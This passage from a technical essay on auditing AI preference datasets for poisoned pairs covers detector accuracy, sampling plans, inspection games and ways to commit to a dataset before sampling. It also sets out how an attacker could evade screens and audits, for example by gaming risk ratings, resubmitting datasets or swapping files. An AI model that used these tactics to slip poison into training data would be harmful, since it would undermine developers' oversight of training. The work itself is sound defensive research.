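Five of the ten set-ups found no poisoned examples. The best, a detector called CVDD applied to responses, found 39% of them with a precision of 37%. The same detector found none when applied to instructions, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which part of the text to check. Furukawa and Oprea also set the anomaly detectors to flag 2% of examples because they knew about 2% were poisoned. If 0.25% of examples were poisoned, CVDD's precision would be about 7%.

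The language-model judge found only 4% of the poisoned examples and flagged a slightly larger share of the honest ones, so choosing examples at random would have worked about as well. Both experiments screened with a language model, but one caught about ten times the share of poison that the other did. A screen's sensitivity depends on the attack, as it does for human reviewers.

### Screens that start from known examples

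More accurate detectors exist for images, but they need information that an auditor may not have, such as a known clean dataset. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) compares a model trained on a clean dataset with one trained on the poisoned version. For each new image, the test lists the labels that are plausible under each model and flags the image if the two lists have no label in common.

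The test was run on 500 poisoned and 500 clean images that neither model had seen. In one typical result on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it missed 1.4% of the poisoned images and flagged 1.0% of the clean ones. At 0.25% contamination, about 20% of the items flagged at those rates would be poisoned. In several experiments on traffic-sign images, the test flagged no clean images. But by the rule of three, zero false flags in 500 clean images is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.6%, or about 600 false flags in 100,000 pairs.

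The test detects successful attacks much better than unsuccessful ones. At the lowest dose of poison, where the attack on traffic signs hardly worked, the test missed more than 99% of the poisoned images. The actual doses are uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about whether its poison rates are percentages or fractions. More importantly, an auditor with a clean copy of a preference dataset could compare it with the suspect copy to see which pairs had changed.

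*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening method that needs only a few examples already classified by an expert. The method first trains a network on a separate set of photographs so that similar images get similar numerical descriptions. It then uses 20 images known to be clean and two known to be poisoned to screen the rest. For each remaining image, it weights these 22 by their similarity to that image, and removes the image if the two poisoned examples make up at least half of the total weight.

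In CIFAR-10, SAGE found 480 to 500 of the 500 poisoned images and removed 769 to 995 images in total. A further test used 100,000 images with 250 poisoned ones, the same numbers as in the running example. SAGE removed an average of 187 images, of which 126 (67%) were poisoned, but it missed about half of the poisoned images. EPIC, another method in the comparison, removed about 40,000 images and caught 87 poisoned ones, fewer than the 100 or so that removing 40,000 at random would have caught.

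The table compares the detectors at a contamination rate of 0.25% in 100,000 items. The figures for Lamerton and Roger use the expected number of poisoned transcripts.

| Detector | Poisoned items caught | Honest items flagged | Total flags in 100,000 | Precision at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model monitor, conversations (Lamerton and Roger) | about 40% | about 2% | 2,250 | 5% |
| CVDD, responses (Furukawa and Oprea) | 39% | 1.3% | 1,400 | 7% |
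| Language-model judge, whole examples (Furukawa and Oprea) | 4% | 4.7% | 4,700 | 0.2% |
| Comparison with a clean copy, CIFAR-10 (Esfandiari and colleagues) | 98.6% | 1.0% | 1,240 | 20% |
| SAGE, CIFAR-10 (Han and colleagues) | 96–100% | 0.6–1.0% | 800–1,300 | 19–31% |
| SAGE, 100,000 images (Han and colleagues) | 50% | 0.06% | 187 | 67% |

Nobody seems to have tested SAGE on preference pairs, and similar wording may not reveal poison as well as similar pixels do. SAGE also can't start until somebody has found poison. In the running example, an expert who reads pairs at random needs about 800 checks on average to find two poisoned ones, which costs about $6,600. By then the auditor has grounds to reject the dataset, so a tool like SAGE is more useful for estimating the extent of an attack or cleaning up after one.

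The known clean examples need to cover the whole dataset. SAGE removed about 200 honest images when Han and colleagues took two clean examples from each of the ten categories, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they drew the examples at random. For preference data, full coverage would presumably require honest pairs from every major topic and source.

### What an auditor gains from flags

Even a screen with 5% precision can save a lot of reading. If 100 of the 2,250 flagged pairs are poisoned, an expert who reads about 65 of them in random order has a 95% chance of finding one. That costs about $540, compared with $9,900 for reading 1,190 random pairs. Reading flagged pairs first makes sense because the audit ends once one poisoned pair is confirmed.

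If the expert finds nothing in the flagged pairs, however, the auditor learns little about attacks that the screen can't detect. Suppose the screen flags 1,000 honest pairs and misses all 250 poisoned ones. An expert still needs to read 1,178 random pairs from the other 99,000 to have a 95% chance of catching the attack. Reading all the flagged pairs as well brings the total to about 2,180 checks, or $18,000. Screening then makes the audit more expensive, though it also gives a very high chance of catching smaller attacks of the kinds it can detect.

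The auditor can measure which kinds of poison a screen catches. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples that a filter should catch, partly to discover whether someone has tampered with the filter. Testing software this way is easier than testing human reviewers, who get tired and change their habits when poison becomes common. An auditor could add 1,000 poisoned pairs of one kind to a copy of the dataset at little cost. If the screen catches 800, its sensitivity to that kind of poison is 80%, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

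A good screen makes an attacker use more poison. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this hardly matters in pre-training. Even if a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker could get enough through by poisoning 0.00029% of a very large model's training data. A preference dataset is much smaller, so the extra poison would make up a larger share of it, which favours the defender. To get 250 poisoned pairs past a screen that removes 80%, an attacker has to plant about 1,250. That rises to about 25,000, a quarter of the dataset, if the screen removes 99%. But this protection disappears if the attacker can write poison that the screen doesn't recognise.

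### Certifying what the screen leaves behind

If a developer removes only the flagged pairs, the auditor needs to know how much poison is still in the dataset. Lawyers have a similar problem in lawsuits, where each side has to hand over relevant documents and software often helps decide which ones people should read. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, describes drawing a random sample, called an elusion sample, from the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. Reviewers read the sample to estimate how many relevant documents the process missed. This method is popular when relevant documents are rare, because directly measuring the share that the software found would take a very large sample.

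For preference data, the discard pile is the set of pairs that the screen didn't flag. The earlier formula for the miss probability also applies to this smaller set, regardless of how the screen works.

An elusion sample covers only the discard pile. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that relying on it alone can lead reviewers to overestimate the share of relevant documents they found, and recommends also sampling the documents people have already read. Auditors face the same risk if an expert wrongly clears a flagged pair as honest, so a second expert should recheck some of the cleared pairs.

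Suppose a screen flags 1,000 of 100,000 pairs, 200 of them poisoned, and the developer removes all 1,000. Of the 99,000 that remain, 50 are poisoned. The dataset is probably much safer, since 50 is close to the dose that had no visible effect in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments. Han and colleagues found that removing about half of 250 poisoned images reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%, but with only 20 trials, that was a drop from 6 successes to 2.

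Confirming that fewer than 50 poisoned pairs remain takes about 5,760 checks and costs $48,000. Without any screening, the same confirmation would take 5,815 checks, so removing four-fifths of the poison saves fewer than 60. The sample size depends on how many remaining poisoned pairs the auditor wants to rule out, not on how many the screen removed.

The cleaned dataset would probably fail too. With 50 poisoned pairs left, an auditor who samples 5,760 pairs would find at least one 95% of the time. Even with only ten left, the dataset would fail about 45% of the time. After a failure, the developer could use the newly found pairs to improve the screen and remove more poison. The auditor would then need a fresh random sample, because results used to improve the screen can't also be used to certify it.

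The auditor could instead keep the original target and confirm only that fewer than 250 poisoned pairs remain, which takes 1,178 checks and costs $9,800. That is harder to defend after the screen has found 200 poisoned pairs, because the auditor now knows that somebody tampered with the dataset, and the 1,178 checks would miss the remaining 50 pairs about 55% of the time. If the auditor finds no poisoned pairs in those checks, the screen may have caught anywhere from 45% to 100% of the poison.

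To estimate how many poisoned pairs the screen missed, the auditor can write realistic imitations of the 200 it found, plant them in the dataset, and see how many the screen catches. If it catches 80%, there were probably about 250 poisoned pairs originally, and about 50 remain. This costs far less than $48,000, but the auditor has to assume that the attacker used only one kind of poison. The elusion sample can also reveal a second kind, provided that the experts recognise it.

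## What if the attacker knows the sampling plan?

An attacker may know that the auditor will read 1,190 of the 100,000 pairs, drawn uniformly at random. This doesn't help the attacker choose where to put the 250 poisoned pairs, because every position in the file has the same 1.19% chance of selection. Knowing the plan does help if the auditor reads some kinds of pairs more than others, or if the attacker can predict the draw. An attacker can also defeat a sound plan by submitting poisoned datasets until one passes.

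### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied such contests since the 1960s, at first for arms control. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector checks whether someone is keeping to a legal obligation they may have an interest in breaking.

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give a simple example. A violator gains 2 if no inspector comes and loses 1 if one does, while someone who complies gains nothing. The inspector gains 1 by catching a violation, loses 2 by missing one, and loses 1 by inspecting someone who complied. Nobody would violate if the inspector always came, so the visits would be wasted, but violating would always bring a gain if the inspector never came. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with the inspector coming two-thirds of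 the time and the other player violating a quarter of the time.

The inspector can reveal these odds. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) shows that an inspector can gain by committing to a randomised schedule, because the other player then complies for as long as inspections remain. An auditor can likewise publish the sample size and the method of drawing, as long as the draw itself stays unknown until the dataset is final.

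A published plan deters only attackers who have something to lose. If a supplier gains l from a successful attack and loses f if caught, an attack is worthwhile when (1 − P)·l > P·f, where P is the audit's detection power. At 95% power, l has to be more than 19 times f. A company with a large contract at stake might not take that risk, but an anonymous contributor who loses nothing when caught has no reason to hold back.

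### The cost of favouring risky pairs

Under uniform sampling, the chance of missing all 250 poisoned pairs is the same whichever pairs the attacker poisons, so the attacker can change only how many pairs are poisoned and how easily reviewers recognise them.

A risk rating gives the attacker a third choice. Suppose that a screen rates 10,000 pairs as risky and the auditor spends 90% of the checks on them. That means 1,071 checks among the risky pairs and 119 among the other 90,000. An attacker who knows how the rating works keeps all 250 poisoned pairs out of the risky group, and then

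P(miss) ≈ (1 − 119/90,000)^250 ≈ 72%

Detection power falls from 95% to 28% with the same number of checks.

This weakness is easy to overlook because, if the poison were spread evenly over the file, the same plan would miss it only 4.4% of the time, slightly less often than uniform sampling does. An auditor who tested the plan by planting poisoned pairs at random would conclude that it worked very well.

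### Equal sampling fractions

To find the plan with the best guarantee, divide the dataset into groups and let f_j be the fraction of group j that the auditor checks. If the attacker puts D_j poisoned pairs in group j and reviewers recognise all poison, the logarithm of the miss probability is approximately

ln P(miss) ≈ Σ D_j·ln(1 − f_j)

Every poisoned pair adds a negative term to this sum. The term is closest to zero in the group with the smallest sampling fraction, so the attacker does best by putting all the poison there, if the group has room. The auditor's guarantee depends only on the smallest fraction.

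With n checks for N pairs, the average fraction is n/N. The smallest fraction can't exceed the average, and it equals the average only if all the fractions are the same. Equal fractions are therefore the minimax plan, the one that minimises the highest miss probability an attacker can cause.

If reviewers recognise poison less often in some groups of pairs than in others, the auditor should equalise s_j·f_j, the sampling fraction times the sensitivity in group j, across the groups. Suppose sensitivity is 90% in one half of the dataset and 45% in the other, perhaps because the second half consists of long legal answers. The auditor should then check about 660 pairs from the first half and 1,320 from the second, or 1,980 in total. Sampling both halves equally would take about 2,650 checks for the same guarantee.

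Published models are less helpful when reviewers differ from one another. McCann and Dahan (2025) note in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* that most models with several inspection resources treat the resources as identical and assume complete information.

Dahan, Sela and Amin (2017), in *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, reach a similar conclusion for pipelines and other networks. When the attacker can spread attacks across the network, the defender has to give every component some chance of being monitored. In their model, the share of attacks that the defender detects doesn't depend on how many the attacker can launch, up to a limit. Uniform sampling of preference pairs has the same property, since it finds 1.19% of the poison on average whether there are 250 poisoned pairs or 2,500. But an audit only needs to find one poisoned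 pair, so larger attacks are still more likely to be detected.

An auditor can check more risky pairs without weakening the guarantee by adding checks instead of taking them from the larger group. Keeping 1,071 checks in the larger group and raising the risky group from 119 to 1,071 takes 952 more checks, which cost about $7,900 at $8.33 each.

*Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* compares airport screening with and without profiling, and finds that the best profiling system does at least as well as none, even when attackers can game the profile. This need not contradict the case for uniform sampling, because that system is designed with gaming in mind, and a designer can presumably give an unreliable profile little weight. The 90% split performs badly because it is designed as if attackers couldn't influence the rating.

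### The square-root rule

There is a well-known argument for a compromise between uniform sampling and concentrating on high risks. Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, imagines a search for one guilty person in a large population. The searcher knows the probability p_i that person i is guilty, and picks people at random with probabilities q_i, possibly picking the same person more than once. The average number of looks needed is

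Σ p_i/q_i

If q_i equals p_i, which Press calls strong profiling, every term is 1 and the average is N. Strong profiling does no better than uniform sampling, which also averages N, because it keeps rechecking the same high-risk but innocent people. The average is lowest when q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i.

In the running example, suppose the auditor believes that the risky tenth holds 90% of the risk. Each risky pair is then 81 times as likely to be poisoned as each pair outside that tenth. The square-root rule samples it nine times as often, so half the checks go to each group. Finding a single poisoned pair would take 36,000 checks on average under this rule, compared with 100,000 under either uniform sampling or strong profiling.

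Press also derives a version for imperfect inspectors, with q_i proportional to √(p_i/s_i), and Hoogstrate and Klaassen reach the same result. Like the minimax rule, this version assigns more looks to places where inspectors are likely to miss something, but the adjustment is smaller.

The table shows how often each plan would miss 250 poisoned pairs with 1,190 checks, none of them repeated.

| Plan | Checks in risky tenth / elsewhere | Poison follows the rating (225 / 25) | Poison spread evenly | All poison outside the risky tenth |
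|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 119 / 1,071 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Square root | 595 / 595 | below 0.001% | 5% | 19% |
| Proportional to risk | 1,071 / 119 | below 0.001% | 4% | 72% |

If the rating is right, both unequal plans are far better than uniform sampling. The square-root rule also limits the damage when the rating is wrong, but its miss probability can still be almost four times the intended 5%.

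The square-root rule solves a different problem from the auditor's. It assumes exactly one guilty item, accurate probabilities, a search that continues until it succeeds, and a searcher who can't avoid checking the same item twice. Hoogstrate and Klaassen leave inaccurate probabilities and an unknown number of guilty items for further research. An auditor of preference data has a limited number of checks and can easily record which pairs reviewers have read. The attacker can also respond to the rating, so a pair's probability of being poisoned depends partly on the plan.

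Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objects to using the square-root rule at airports because security staff need to stop an attacker before the flight, not just find them eventually. In one example, staff can search 220 of 880 passengers. If the passengers' estimated risk probabilities are right, the attacker escapes 75% of the time under uniform sampling, 34% under the square-root rule, and 15% if staff search the 220 highest-risk passengers. But an attacker who could get into the other 660 would always escape if staff searched only the highest-risk passengers. Meng acknowledges that terrorists may game any non-uniform strategy, but the calculation doesn't include this. Under uniform sampling, the attacker's chance of escape stays at 75% whatever they do.

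### Sampling by contributor

An auditor can keep the sampling fractions equal and still do better than a simple random sample against some attacks. Suppose 200 contributors supplied 500 pairs each, and the auditor checks five random pairs from every contributor, or 1,000 in total. If one contributor supplied all 250 poisoned pairs, half of that contributor's pairs are poisoned, and the chance that all five checked pairs are clean is about (1/2)^5, or 3%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would miss the poison 8% of the time, partly because it might include only one or two pairs from that contributor.

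The advantage shrinks quickly when the poison comes from more accounts.

| Contributors sharing the 250 poisoned pairs equally | Missed with five checks per contributor | Missed with a simple random sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| All 200, as evenly as possible | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Sampling by contributor is never worse here and takes the same number of checks, so it makes sense whenever the file records who supplied each pair. An attacker who controls only one account can't spread the poison and has a 3% chance of escaping detection. To issue a certificate, however, the auditor has to assume the case in the bottom row. Six checks per contributor, 1,200 in total, reduce the chance of missing the poison to below 5% in that row and to 1.5% in the top row.

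The number of checks has to grow with the size of the contribution. Suppose one company supplied 50,000 pairs and 100 people supplied 500 each. Ten checks per contributor would add up to 1,010, but only ten would fall on the company's half of the dataset. If the company's pairs included all 250 poisoned ones, the audit would miss them 95% of the time.

Reading everything from a few contributors is riskier still. An auditor who picked two of the 200 contributors at random and read all 1,000 of their pairs would miss a single malicious contributor 99% of the time. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a general result by Avenhaus and Kilgour about dividing effort between two suspects. The inspector should spread the effort if each extra unit adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, and concentrate it on one suspect chosen at random if each unit adds more. Checks of a contributor's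 pairs have diminishing returns. When half of the pairs are poisoned, the first check has a 50% chance of finding poison, the second raises that chance by 25 percentage points, and the third by 12.5.

### A few obvious items or many subtle ones

Whatever the sampling fractions, the attacker must also choose between using a few pairs that reviewers would probably recognise as poisoned and using more pairs that they probably wouldn't. Nuclear inspectors have a long-established method of planning for both.

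The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries haven't diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. Its basic sample-size formula, N(1 − β^(1/D)), is the one used here for poisoned pairs. For the IAEA, D is the smallest number of items someone would have to empty to obtain a chosen quantity of material.

*IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kg of uranium-235. To divert 75 kg, the quantity of concern, someone would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies, so checking five at random gives a 50% chance of detection.

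At a plant that handles loose material, the diverter could instead take a little from many containers. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, where all or most of the material is missing, from partial defects, and from bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. It divides the sample among instruments of different precision. In Geist's example of 200 items of about 5 kg each, the IAEA's software recommends testing six items quickly for gross defects, measuring three more precisely, and measuring one with the most precise method.

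One precise measurement can be enough because subtle diversion has to involve many items. Taking 75 kg equally from all 200 items would remove 7.5% from each, and an instrument with 1% uncertainty could detect that in any of them. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann describe the general method in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* as a series of increasingly sensitive measurements on smaller and smaller samples. The coarser instrument will miss defects smaller than about its standard deviation, however many items the inspectors measure.

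The same method can work for preference data. Suppose the auditor wants to catch either 250 obvious poisoned pairs, which reviewers recognise 90% of the time, or 1,500 subtle ones, which they recognise 2% of the time. About 1,320 ordinary readings are enough for the obvious pairs, but the subtle ones would require about 10,000 and cost $83,000. Now suppose half an hour of investigation, including a search for related pairs and a look at the edit history, raises sensitivity to the subtle kind to 50%. Investigating 400 pairs chosen at random from the 1,320 would be enough. At the adjudicator's rate of $150 an hour, the whole audit would cost about $41,000.

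Nuclear inspectors know how much material a diverter needs, so they know that one who takes half as much from each item must take from twice as many. Nobody knows the equivalent rule for poison, so the 1,500 above is an assumption. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, 212 pairs chosen for their influence on training did as much harm as 1,700 random ones, and influential pairs don't necessarily look more suspicious to a reviewer.

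Nuclear safeguards inspectors face a related problem, because their standard sampling formula assumes that every item contains the average amount of nuclear material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when amounts vary and the diverter empties as few items as possible. A diverter who picks the fullest items may need fewer than the formula assumes, so the planned sample may be too small. An auditor should likewise base the target count on the most effective pairs an attacker could plausibly choose, rather than average ones.

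In the extreme case, reviewers can't recognise the poison at all. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison in fine-tuning data that none of the data-level defences it tested could remove. If reviewers can't recognise such poison either, a larger sample doesn't help. Sampling guarantees therefore cover only the kinds of poison that reviewers have some chance of recognising.

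### Fixing the dataset before the draw

The calculations also assume that nobody can change the dataset after learning which pairs are in the sample. In the running example, a sample of 1,190 contains about three poisoned pairs on average. A supplier who saw the list of selected pairs before handing over the file could replace those three and pass the audit with the other 247 poisoned pairs still in the dataset.

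To prevent this, the supplier should first finish the file, give every pair a permanent number and publish a hash of the whole file. The auditor then obtains a random value that nobody could have known earlier, such as the result of a scheduled public lottery or dice rolled in front of both parties. A published program turns that value into a list of 1,190 pair numbers. Anyone with the file can repeat the draw, which also protects against an auditor who secretly picks a favourable sample. Before training, the developer computes the file's hash again to confirm that it is the file the auditor sampled.

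The random value has to come from a source that the supplier can't influence. If it were the hash itself, the supplier could keep making small edits, such as adding a space, and check which pairs each new hash selects. About one version in 20 would produce a sample without any poisoned pairs, and a computer could find one almost immediately.

Nuclear inspectors use similar precautions. At some fuel plants, the operator sends records of its activities to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates, so the operator has committed to its figures by the time inspectors check them. The IAEA also inspects several sites at once, in case the sites lend each other material to have it counted twice. The equivalent trick with a dataset is to show the auditor a clean copy and train on a different one. Comparing the hashes of the two copies would expose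 this.

Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes keeping a tamper-proof record of all the data used to train a model. An audit of one dataset doesn't help if an insider can add other data later.

The note also suggests that companies may need to restrict access to the details of their filters, in case attackers can keep adjusting their poison until it gets through. The auditor can still publish the sampling plan, because knowing the sampling fraction doesn't help an attacker place poison. But knowing what the screen checks for, or which kinds of poison the auditor plants to test reviewers, could help an attacker create poison that reviewers miss.

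Auditing a dataset delivered in instalments also takes care, because the attacker may be able to tell when no audits remain. In the game that von Stengel studies, the inspectee can count the inspector's visits. Suppose there are two periods, the inspector can visit only once, and the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from a successful violation. The inspector should then visit in the first period only a third of the time, because after an early visit the inspectee knows it can violate safely in the second.

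In the same way, a supplier who delivers weekly batches could learn that the auditor has used up the budget. For a contract with six equal batches, the auditor can avoid this by checking about 200 random pairs from each. The supplier then gains nothing by waiting, because the auditor still has a 95% chance of detecting an attack confined to one batch.

### Limiting resubmission

A 5% miss probability applies to one audit. If a rejected supplier can keep submitting datasets with 250 poisoned pairs each, and each audit uses a fresh sample, the chance that at least one of k submissions passes is 1 − 0.95^k, which reaches 51% after 14 submissions.

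This assumes that the supplier learns nothing from a rejection. If the auditor explains which pair exposed the attack, the attacker learns what reviewers can recognise and may make the next version harder to detect. It is safer to give a dishonest supplier only the verdict. But if someone else tampered with an honest supplier's file, the supplier needs the details to find out what happened, so the auditor may have to investigate before deciding how much to reveal.

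If the auditor allows several attempts, each one needs a stricter risk limit. Keeping the total risk at 5% takes 1,616 checks per attempt for three attempts and 2,217 per attempt for 14. The auditor can also allow unlimited attempts and keep the total risk below 5% by accepting a 2.5% risk on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and halving the risk each time after that. The first audit then takes 1,463 checks, and each later one takes about 270 more than the one before.

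These limits work only if the auditor can tell that the attempts come from the same source. A supplier could return under another name or offer similar datasets to 14 different developers, each of which would think it was the first attempt. To prevent this, developers would have to verify their suppliers' identities and share records of confirmed tampering. Sharing these records would also give suppliers more to lose if they were caught.
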